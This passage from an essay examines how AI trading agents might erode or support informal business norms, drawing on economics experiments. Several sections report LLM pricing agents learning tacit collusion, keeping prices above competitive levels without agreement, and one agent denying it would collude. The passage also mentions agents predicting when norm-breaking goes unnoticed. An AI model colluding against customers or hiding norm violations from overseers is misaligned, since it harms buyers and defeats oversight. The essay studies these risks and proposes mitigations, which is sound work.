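These numbers depend on the assumed thresholds. If thresholds ran only from 20 to 60 percent, the norm could survive until agents made up 40 percent of the market. If three in ten traders ignored the norm whatever others did, like the free riders in Zurich, the example market would have collapsed before any agent arrived. Real markets hold up better partly because people have other reasons to behave well, including repeat business. Traders can also tell one another apart. The dress company cares whether its own sewing shop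 will call, and it can judge that from ten years of working with the shop instead of from the market average.

### When the agents keep the norm

In the example, the damage depends on how often agents break the norm as well as on how many there are. Everyone continues as long as the agents' share of the market, multiplied by the fraction of the time they break the norm, is no more than 20 percent. If half the traders were agents, people would therefore continue as long as the agents kept the norm at least 60 percent of the time.

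Agents that always kept the norm could even revive it. Suppose every person has stopped cooperating, and reliable agents then make up slightly more than 20 percent of traders. The least demanding people start to cooperate again, which persuades the next few, until everyone does. Agents that copied last month's average would leave the tipping point at 50 percent, where it was without agents. Imitation may help more in other settings. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites a model by Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami in which agents that mimicked the players made it easier for cooperation to take hold.

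Current agents could strengthen or weaken a market's norms, since their conduct varies so much with the model and the instructions. In a repeated game described in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely cheated first, whereas the GPT-5.1 sellers described earlier cheated nearly all the time unless told to be fair.

Software that doesn't trade can also help people cooperate. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* describes a 30-round game in which players who cooperated paid five cents per neighbor to give each neighbor ten. Players could sometimes form or break ties after seeing how others had behaved. Autonomous agents that intervened in these ties increased cooperation among the people.

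### Cheating that passes from trader to trader

Threshold models assume that people know roughly what everyone else is doing, but in a large market, a trader may know only how its own partners have behaved. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community can sustain cooperation even then.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes how cheating can spread among traders who meet at random and can't recognize one another. Each trader deals honestly until someone cheats them, and from then on cheats everyone they meet. One cheat creates a second, those two create two more, and eventually the cheating reaches the trader who started it. If traders are patient enough, this threat keeps them all honest. Cheating would spread fast enough for the threat to work even in quite large markets.

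However, the threat does not deter a trader who will cheat regardless. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky studied a market where each trader has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. If the market is anonymous and large enough, cooperation almost disappears, no matter how patient the other traders are. If an honest trader starts cheating every time, the market looks to everyone else as if it had one more habitual cheat. In a market of thousands, this hardly changes how others behave, so the trader gains from each deal and loses very little later, and every other honest trader has the same incentive to cheat.

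An agent told to take every advantage is a trader of this kind. The result also holds when traders recognize one another, if the market is so large that any two rarely meet. Pairs that meet often, such as the dress company and the sewing shop, can protect themselves by basing their cooperation only on each other's conduct. The model therefore suggests that stubborn cheats would do the most damage to honesty between traders who deal with each other only occasionally.

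Information about other traders can prevent the collapse. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again if traders can gossip freely about everyone they know of. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, examine a market where traders see only a few of a new partner's past actions. If a trader gains more by cheating an honest partner than by cheating another cheat, this information doesn't help, and a few committed traders are enough to rule out full cooperation. If a trader gains more by cheating another cheat, honest dealing can survive. Traders then cooperate with anyone whose record looks clean and cheat anyone whose record shows at least two instances of cheating.

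Heller and Mohlin also find that a record of how a trader treated honest partners works in both cases. Traders can then punish a cheat without damaging their own reputations.

Kandori's mechanism is more useful as a warning than as a description of how people behave. Heller and Mohlin note that people in experiments haven't followed its strategy of cheating everyone after one bad experience. Still, a bad experience seems to affect how people treat others afterward to some extent.

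### Do people pass on what a machine did to them?

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants first played ten rounds of a game in which cheating always earned a player more than cooperating, but both players did better if both cooperated than if both cheated. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Every first partner was actually a simple program that always cooperated, always cheated, acted at random or copied the participant's last move (*tit for tat*). Participants then played with a new partner, who was a real person.

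In the first experiment, people who had faced a cheating program gradually cooperated less with the new partner than people who had faced a random program. Those who had faced tit for tat had about three times the odds of cooperating. This difference appeared in the opening round, before the new partner had done anything.

People who believed they had played with a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the next person as people who believed they had played with a human, however the program behaved. Replacing a fair purchasing manager with an equally fair agent might therefore make suppliers slightly less generous to their other customers. But the label had a smaller effect than the difference between a tit-for-tat partner and a random one, so an agent that returned favors could still leave suppliers more cooperative than an erratic human would. The participants were strangers who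 played in a single session, so how long these effects last remains an open question.

Norms may hold up better in groups than in pairs. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put one bot in a group with three people for ten rounds of a contribution game. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Participants saw only the group's total, and some of them believed the fourth member was human.

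People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given before. Contributions fell gradually in all versions, and the bot's strategy made little or no difference. Calling the bot an AI changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. A bot that gave nothing made up a quarter of its group. That share would have destroyed the norm in the garment example, but people here gave about as much as they did alongside a generous bot. With only about 40 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and ten rounds may be too few for a slow collapse. The result still counts against the idea that people closely watch the average and give up as soon as it disappoints them.

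### How many traders it takes to change a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues measured a tipping point directly in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people and formed ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to push a different name and never give in.

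When these committed people made up less than a quarter of the group, on average only 6 percent of the others were using the new name by the last round. When they made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the group adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single committed person, and only the group with the additional person adopted the new name.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent tipping point isn't universal. In their model, it rises with the number of past rounds people remember. Commercial norms also differ from naming conventions. Nobody gains by being the only person to use a different name, but a shop that skips the phone call about bad fabric saves time and trouble. A norm that takes effort to keep might therefore break more easily than a naming convention and be harder to restore.

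Other evidence suggests that norms can be hard to change, because pressure to conform can protect harmful norms as well as useful ones. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gradually changed what people in small experimental societies wanted, until an old norm did more harm than good. In 96 percent of the societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could choose the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, and the harmful norm survived.

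Language models also have tipping points, but these vary widely. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents played a similar game using letters of the alphabet. Two agents gained points when they chose the same letter and lost points when they didn't, and each could see its last few rounds. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models each settled on a shared letter without being told to.

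The researchers then added agents that always chose another letter. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Agents running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned a convention without any of these added agents. Populations also favored certain letters even when agents tested alone had no preference between them.

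A firm that tested one agent carefully could therefore be wrong about how a thousand of them would behave together. It also couldn't assume that the human figure of about a quarter applied to its agents. But the letters had no moral content, and these models are now old. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations like these.

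Committed minorities may also form more easily among agents than among people. Centola's team had to recruit and instruct each committed participant, but one update to a widely used model could create a committed minority even if no one meant to change the market's customs.

### Broken promises after takeovers

In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that shareholders gained from the hostile takeovers of the 1980s partly because the takeovers broke implicit promises to workers and suppliers. Workers may accept low pay when young because they expect the firm to reward them later, and suppliers may buy special equipment because they expect orders to continue. Managers known for keeping their word make such arrangements possible. A raider who has promised nothing can replace those managers, cut wages and drop suppliers.

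The share price rises partly because money has moved from workers and suppliers to shareholders, although the rise looks like a gain in efficiency. Shleifer and Summers estimated that in Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA, union members lost more in wages than shareholders gained from the takeover premium, the amount a buyer pays above the market price. The larger harm would come later, if workers and suppliers stopped relying on unwritten promises. A new purchasing agent with a savings target is in a similar position to the raider, because it inherits ten years of favors that it never agreed to return.

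Later tests gave the argument limited support. Joshua Rosett studied union wage contracts and found that workers' losses could explain only a small part of takeover premiums. Jeffrey Pontiff, Shleifer and Michael Weisbach found that buyers took surplus money out of company pension funds nearly twice as often after hostile takeovers as after friendly ones. This fits the idea of a broken promise, but even when buyers took the money, it came to only about a tenth of the premium.

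Some new owners did break implicit promises, but this doesn't seem to have been the main source of the gains. Because these tests looked only at the companies that changed hands, they can't show whether workers elsewhere read about TWA and came to trust their own employers less, which is the effect that matters most for the erosion claim.

### When trading left the floor

Financial markets have already replaced many personal dealings with software. Until the late twentieth century, traders in Chicago's futures pits shouted and signaled to one another face to face. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the change to electronic trading, found that reputation and reciprocity had mattered a great deal in the pits. In an electronic market, a computer matches orders, and traders usually don't know who is on the other side of a trade.

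In *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange*, Robert Battalio, Andrew Ellul and Robert Jennings studied what happened when the exchange moved a stock to a different spot on its floor. The specialist, who managed trading in that stock, moved with it, but many of the brokers stayed behind. Trading costs rose around the move, and they rose more for stocks that lost more of their usual brokers. Brokers who moved with the stock paid less to trade than newcomers did. The company behind the stock had not changed, so the most likely explanation is the loss of personal ties between the specialist and the brokers.

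A broader test came in March 2020, when the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor because of Covid-19 and trading continued electronically. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch compared affected stocks with others in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* They found that trading costs and volatility rose without the floor and prices became less accurate, especially around the opening and closing auctions. Algorithms already did most of the trading, so even a small human presence seems to have been useful.

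The floor traders may have been useful because they trusted one another or because they judged unusual orders better than the software did, and we can't tell which from the closure. The brokers who stayed behind when a stock moved are better evidence for the value of relationships.

Algorithmic trading has also lowered trading costs, mainly for large stocks, according to *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, in which Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York exchange's gradual introduction of automated quotes in 2003. Shares are standardized, as zippers are, and clearing houses guarantee that each side will pay and deliver, so stock traders can do without much of the trust that a sewing shop needs. This precedent shows that a market can lose most of its personal relationships and still work well if institutions take over what those relationships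 did.

### Whether markets themselves weaken morals

If market dealing in general made people less moral, AI agents that led to more of it would add to the harm even if they behaved well. The best-known evidence that markets have this effect is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They gave people a choice between ten euros and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. When people decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In a market where a buyer and a seller could split 20 euros if they agreed to let the mouse die, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept ten euros or less.

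Falk and Szech thought that trading partners share the guilt and that seeing others trade makes it seem acceptable. But the people in their market made repeated decisions, while those who decided alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. They found that repetition explained the decline, because people who made the same choice repeatedly outside a market also became less moral. For trading agents, this makes routine a greater concern than markets, since a manager who approves the same hard bargain every week may stop noticing it.

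A much larger project tested whether competition harms moral behavior. Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own experiments, then ran 45 of the designs with about 18,000 people. On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The results varied so much between designs that any single experiment could have been misleading.

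Evidence from whole societies, however, links markets with fairer treatment of strangers. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in small-scale societies around the world play bargaining games with real money. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who traded little outside their families, offered a stranger about a quarter of the money on average, while people in more market-oriented places often offered close to half. The team later measured how much of their food people bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing for it. People in communities that bought more tended to make fairer offers to strangers.

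Henrich and colleagues argue that norms of fairness toward strangers developed along with markets and helped them grow. Their data can't show which came first, since people who already treated strangers fairly would have found it easier to trade with them. Their comparison also covers very long periods, whereas the experiments on mice and competition lasted an hour or two, so both findings could be right. But if people do learn fairness by dealing with strangers, they may have to do the dealing themselves to learn it.

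## Which norms an agent should keep, and how it can be built to keep them

Some norms that traders share are bad for everyone else. Suppose the sewing shops of New York have an unwritten understanding that none of them will win another's customer by charging less. Each shop keeps it because the others do, and a shop that breaks it is snubbed at the next trade dinner. This is as much an informal norm as the phone call about puckering fabric, but it makes the dress company pay more on every order. An agent that faithfully kept the customs of the garment trade would keep this one too.

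### High prices without an agreement

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs competing in a simulated market consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

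Those programs needed so much training that it was unclear whether firms would ever use them, but language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two pricing agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was also a machine. If a unit costs $1 to make, two sellers who thought only about the current round would charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge $1.92. The GPT-4 agents mostly ended up charging well above $1.47. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79.

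Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices. GPT-4 agents charged $1.69 on average when their instructions included a reminder that a lower price sells more, and considerably more when the instructions instead contained a repeated warning not to undermine profitability. Some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about four cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the old notes, so erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

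The profits that follow from the researchers' demand formula show what holds such prices up.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Seller A gains about 7.2 once by cutting its price to $1.66. If both sellers then charge $1.47, A loses about 11.5 in every later round. High prices therefore last as long as 7.2 is no greater than 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which only requires δ to be at least about 0.39. The same condition gave the sewing shop a reason to keep its finishing careful, but here the promise is to overcharge customers, who have no part in the relationship.

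High prices aren't inevitable. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient sellers, both agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 7 percent when one of the two had less market data, and to 3 percent with five sellers. With three sellers, however, it rose to 36 percent, so adding one competitor doesn't always lower prices.

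How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer and simpler learning programs usually end up charging close to cost. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that got a summary of past results and chose a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds drifted toward the competitive level when they faced each other. The two setups differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss part of the cause.

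All of these markets were simulated. The best evidence from a real market, which Keppo and colleagues cite, comes from German gas stations, where pricing software raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

American competition law mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and two agents that simply watch each other's prices may never make one. Asking the agent wouldn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no.

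### Favors for some people

Personal bargaining can harm outsiders in another way, because a person who is free to do a favor is also free to withhold it. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers to car dealerships in more than 300 paired visits. The testers all used the same bargaining script, but the dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than to white men.

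Buying through a machine seems to reduce this kind of discrimination. Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso found that Black and Hispanic customers who bought cars in the usual way paid about 2 percent more than other buyers, while those who used an internet referral service paid nearly the same as white buyers. The internet buyers may have been better informed to begin with, but the service also hid some of the cues salespeople use to judge how much a customer will pay.

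The evidence is more mixed in lending. Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues studied the emergency loans that American small businesses received during the Covid-19 pandemic. The lenders bore no credit risk, so they had little financial reason to turn a business away. Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, and traditional banks lent more to them after automating their own loan processing. Existing relationships with banks couldn't fully explain this pattern.

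Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues found less improvement in mortgages. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky white borrowers, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. Online lenders had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans, but about the same gap as other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Software can learn to charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, even without any animus toward them.

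These findings complicate Uzzi's result that firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest. Borrowers who have never had the chance to meet a banker don't get that better rate.

### Who pays for a norm

One rough way to judge a norm is to ask whether it harms people who have no say in it. The phone call about bad fabric takes the shop a few minutes and saves the dress company 500 dresses, and nobody else loses. The shops' pact on prices works only because buyers pay more. Many norms fall in between. When the dress company stays with its usual shop through a slack month, it preserves what the shop has learned about its fabrics but also shuts out a newcomer who might do the work better.

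An agent can't tell good norms from bad ones by how traders react when a norm is broken, because members of a cartel may resent a price-cutter as sincerely as they resent a thief. Secrecy is a better clue, since cartels usually hide, but a norm practiced openly can still be bad. Businesses in the segregated American South openly turned Black customers away. An agent therefore needs some standards from outside the trade, such as competition and discrimination law, and its designers have to decide what it must never learn from the people around it.

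### Trying less hard

Designers could protect unwritten norms by making an agent pursue its measured goal less intensely, for the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom favored weak bonuses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of intensity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one model's scores as the true quality of a language model's answers, trained other models to imitate those scores imperfectly, and then optimized the answers to score well on an imitation. As they optimized harder, the true scores rose at first and then fell.

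For one of the methods, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original behavior. The true value of pressing a supplier in the purchasing example, p(1 − p/20), followed a curve of the same shape. Stopping early would help in both cases if somebody knows roughly where the peak is.

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule in 2016 that doesn't require knowing the peak. Her *quantilizer* starts with the actions an ordinary person might take, ranks them by measured reward, and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth, instead of taking the best. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the ordinary person would.

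Suppose the pressure purchasing managers put on their suppliers is spread evenly between 4 and 12. An agent that picked from the top tenth would press at about 11.6, which gives a true value of about $4,870, close to the best possible $5,000. If the managers' pressure ranged from 0 to 20, the agent would press at about 19, and the true value would fall to about $930. So the agent is only as restrained as the people whose behavior it starts from. It would also inherit their prejudices. A quantilizer that started from the car dealers' behavior would keep charging Black customers more.

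### Counting future business

An agent that ignores next year's business might behave better if its objective included that business. The dress company could estimate what goodwill is worth and subtract whatever the agent uses up. Suppose it rewards the agent for p − kp²/20, where k is the company's estimate of goodwill divided by its real value. The agent will then choose a pressure of 10/k. At least in this example, it is much safer to guess too high than too low. If the company values goodwill at half its real value, the pressure is 20 and the company gains nothing overall, but if it values goodwill at twice its real value, the pressure is 5 and the company still gains $3,750.

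Some evidence suggests that agents respond to a longer or shorter time horizon. Keppo and colleagues used the prompt to set how patient their agents were. Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price, but when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted, prices were about 10 percent higher. However, when Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price only fell from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The instruction may have failed because it was mild and the agents' goal still covered many rounds. A firm that wants a particular horizon should probably state it explicitly and check what the agent does.

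These results also show a problem with the idea, which is that patience makes an agent a better partner to rivals as well as suppliers. A firm that lengthens its agent's horizon may therefore get more careful purchasing but less competitive pricing. The firm could try to have the agent count future business with suppliers and customers but not the future restraint of competitors, though none of these experiments tested this.

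Another approach is to make overcharging unprofitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tried this with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices in the earlier research. The table shows how far prices had moved from the competitive level (0 percent) toward the monopoly level (100 percent).

| Change | Average position | Runs above the competitive price |
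|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty subtracted from profit | 8% | 3 of 7 |

Nobody told the agents about the penalty, so they saw only that high prices had become less profitable. With seven runs of each kind, the exact percentages are unreliable, but their order is plausible. However, Garra calculated the penalty from the competitive price, which is easy to work out in a simulation but very hard to know in a real market.

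The prospect of future business also protects only people who can take their business elsewhere. If the sewing shop depends on the dress company for nearly all its work, the company can squeeze the shop for years without losing it as a supplier. An agent that correctly judged how much the relationship was worth to its principal's profit might therefore still squeeze the shop.

### Watching what people punish

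In a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argued that a person placed in any human community could work out its rules by watching, and that AI systems need this general ability more than they need a list of norms. This ability is the normative competence that she and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had called for earlier. She rejects the idea of giving an AI system a fixed set of values. As an example of a system that lacks normative competence, she described an image generator that produced unsuitable pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after its developers had taught it not to draw only white men. A human illustrator would have understood the context or asked what the picture was for.

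Hadfield thinks researchers pay too much attention to what people do and too little to what they punish. A newcomer should notice which acts draw criticism and whose judgment people accept when they disagree, which may be that of a council of elders or a court, depending on the community. Her laboratory has been testing a "normative module", which in its simple form is a prompt that directs an agent's attention to punishment and to these institutions. Some tests use "silly rules", whose content is arbitrary, so an agent can't guess them from general knowledge. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Atrisha Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues reported that agents with such a module cooperated more stably than agents without one.

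This approach could in principle discover a custom that exists only between the dress company and its shop, which an agent could not learn by reading. But it might also teach the agent harmful norms. An agent that watched whom the sewing shops snubbed would learn not to cut prices. Hadfield's emphasis on institutions partly addresses this problem, because a competent agent would recognize that a court has more authority than a trade dinner. But the law does not prohibit a good deal of harmful conduct, including some of the silent price-matching described above.

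As with the robot and the vase, the agent must also be deterred by the disapproval it predicts. Otherwise it could use its predictions to work out when nobody will notice that it has broken a norm.

### Training on a moral formula

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe a way to give a model particular values and then measure whether it has them. Researchers first have the model play games that economists have used with people, such as trust and ultimatum games, and estimate how much weight it puts on different motives. They then write a formula for the preferences they want, use it to generate a few hundred examples of correct choices with reasons, and train the model on them. Finally, they test the model in situations the training didn't cover.

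Before training, GPT-4o differed from people mainly in how much it disliked being ahead.

| Motive | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having more than the other player | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Dislike of having less than the other player | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way | about 0 | 0.10 |

The model cooperated readily, but its choices depended little on the stakes or on its prediction of the other player's move. Telling it to act selfishly or morally changed its average behavior only modestly, while training had a much larger effect.

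In a pricing simulation, the untrained model's prices drifted up to the monopoly level, and sometimes above it, when it was instructed not to undermine profits. A version trained to be purely selfish also settled at the monopoly price. A version trained to give weight to the "if everyone did this" motive resisted stable collusion, and moved toward competitive prices when its instructions encouraged exploration.

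This is promising but also rather odd. In the formula that Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull developed for this motive, a person maximizes

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the other person does y, and κ is the weight on the moral motive. If "everyone" means the two sellers, this formula favors high prices, because each seller earns the most when both charge what a monopolist would. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the price in a single round would rise from $1.47 when κ is 0 to $1.71 when κ is 0.5 and $1.92 when κ is 1.

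The trained model's lower prices therefore probably came from something other than the formula, perhaps the written reasons in the training examples. Knowing the cause would help designers, since they can't rely on a lesson that the formula doesn't contain. Like the shops' pact, the formula also leaves open whether customers count as part of "everyone".

The training carried over to some other tasks. The model's score for resisting prompts designed to get around safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. However, it made things up as often as before. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Chen and colleagues say much work remains to establish how far such training transfers.

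### A duty not to deceive

A fixed duty of honesty avoids several of these difficulties. The agent doesn't have to estimate what goodwill is worth, and it owes honesty to customers, suppliers and competitors alike. Because the duty limits how the agent may pursue its objective, no saving can justify inventing a quote. Such a duty would have ruled out much of what the vending-machine agents did to their suppliers.

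Such a duty has to be specific, because a general reminder about integrity did little to stop most of Köbis and colleagues' agents from cheating. It also has to last through later training. El and Zou's experiment suggests that a firm that trains an honest model further on its own sales figures could erode the duty without meaning to, so it should test the model again afterward.

An agent can also do a lot of harm without lying. The agents that kept prices high in these experiments did not need to lie. An agent can truthfully tell the sewing shop that it knows the shop has no other work this month and that it will pay only $18 a dress. A designer can add other fixed duties, such as not discriminating by race and not coordinating prices with competitors. It is much harder to write a fixed rule for how far an agent may press a supplier who is in trouble.

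### Leaving the relationship to a person

The dress company could let its agent compare prices and place routine orders, but leave the owner to make decisions that affect the relationship with the shop. If each question takes $20 worth of the owner's time and a wrong decision about the shop would cost $2,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent. But this requires an agent that can estimate that chance, and the phone agents in iPrefBench failed to ask about most of the details that only the user could supply.

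A short list of decisions that need the owner's approval would be more dependable than leaving the agent to judge which cases are delicate. The agent might have to ask before dropping a supplier the owner has used for more than a year, charging a late fee for the first time, or refusing help in an emergency. The list would have to stay short, because an owner who approves 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir also found that repetition made people's choices less moral, which is another reason to keep such decisions rare.

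People also have prejudices, and giving a manager the final word on every customer's price would restore the discretion that the car dealers abused. It makes more sense to have a person handle a firm's dealings with its established partners, and to require prices for strangers to follow rules that somebody can check.

### The lawyer as a model

Lawyers have long had to be loyal to one side while owing some obligations to the other. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been asking law firms how they balance the two. According to a summary on the Swedish news site Realtid, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the company wants to understand how lawyers push for their client while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It has explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. It is also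 weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes this work as a search for "negotiation norms" between models. The account rests on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic takes a more definite position. Its constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else it meets. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation" but should not represent that party's interests. Under this standard, an agent may refuse to reveal that the dress company would pay $26, and it need not get the shop a good price. The agents in Project Swap that took worse books so that others could have one arguably did more than the standard requires.

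The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct make a similar distinction. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, or help a client commit a crime or fraud, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the opponent. The lawyer must also follow the client's decision on whether to settle.

The two standards seem to differ on bluffing. By convention, the Model Rules don't treat a statement about how much a client would accept as a statement of material fact, so a lawyer can usually say that a client won't go above $24 when it would pay $26 without breaking them. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, even in small matters, so an agent that followed it would have to decline to discuss the limit. That may cost its principal a little money, but a supplier who deals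 with the agent every week can believe what it does say.

A lawyer is still an awkward model for a purchasing agent. The businessmen Macaulay studied often kept lawyers out of their disputes because they wanted to go on trading, and the rules lawyers follow are mostly about avoiding wrongs. Those rules give a buyer no reason to find another use for puckered fabric before refusing to pay. The dress company's agent would need instructions that include keeping the shop as a supplier among the client's goals. These could naturally go in the signed mandate that Anthropic has explored.

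### Who would choose the softer agent?

One objection to all these proposals is that a firm will prefer an agent that concedes less, and there is evidence for this. Fish and colleagues paired an agent that tried to avoid undermining profits with one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, and the second agent earned more. In one of Köbis and colleagues' studies, participants who chose between agents preferred the dishonest ones.

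In pricing, however, this benefits customers. The agent that lost was holding back from competing, and its rival undercut it, as a competitor should. Competition between principals weakens good and bad norms alike, so it can break up the sewing shops' pact as well as the habit of calling about bad fabric.

Whether an agent recovers the cost of keeping a worthwhile norm depends largely on whether the other side can recognize restraint. Suppose a considerate agent gives up $100 on an order, and a supplier who notices will later return favors worth $250. The agent comes out ahead on average if more than 40 percent of suppliers notice. The dress company's own shop surely would, but a supplier that sees only an anonymous bid probably wouldn't unless the market has a reliable way to identify the bidder.

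Some restraint will never be profitable, such as fairness toward a captive supplier or a customer who won't return. Such restraint can survive competition only if rivals have to show it too. Clients can't outbid each other for lawyers who are allowed to commit fraud, because no lawyer is allowed to. A developer can achieve something similar among its own customers by giving all its models the same duties, although a firm that dislikes those duties can switch to another developer or retrain an open model.

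Whether a firm would switch to a more ruthless agent depends on what it would gain. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one improved results by six times as much. On those figures, a firm that replaced a strong, considerate agent with a weak, ruthless one would do worse. But those agents were trading books among colleagues, and the best models from competing developers probably differ less in strength than those two Anthropic models do.

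## How market rules can support or replace trust between agents

Suppose the sewing shop has no room for another order, and the dress company's agent finds a second shop that the company has never used. Nobody like Norman, who brought two strangers together in Uzzi's study, can vouch for the second shop. The company might still place the order if it knew the shop would have to pay for any fabric it ruined.

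The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called this kind of confidence *assurance*. A buyer has assurance when it expects good conduct because the seller would lose by behaving badly. Yamagishi reserved "trust" for the expectation that someone means well, which matters most when incentives don't guarantee good conduct. The dress company has both kinds of confidence in its old shop. It knows the owner wants next season's orders, and it believes he would call about puckered fabric even if he were about to retire.

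People who can rely on assurance may get little practice in judging whom to trust. As Bohnet, Frey and Huck recount in *More Order with Less Law* (2000), Yamagishi and two colleagues argued that Japanese people were less trusting than Americans because Japan had more structures that provide assurance.

Market rules can provide assurance only about things an outsider can check. A marketplace can find out whether 500 dresses arrived on Friday and whether the buyer paid, but not easily whether a seamstress noticed the fabric puckering and kept quiet. Formal rules can therefore take over much of the work of identifying and punishing cheats, but they can do little to get the seamstress to phone about a problem she has noticed.

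### Knowing who is on the other side

People can punish a cheat in a market only if they can find the cheat again. Hadfield and Koh note that legal identity emerged as trade and cities grew and people began to deal with others beyond the locals they knew well. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could go to court to enforce a contract. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. AI agents had no comparable system when Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025.

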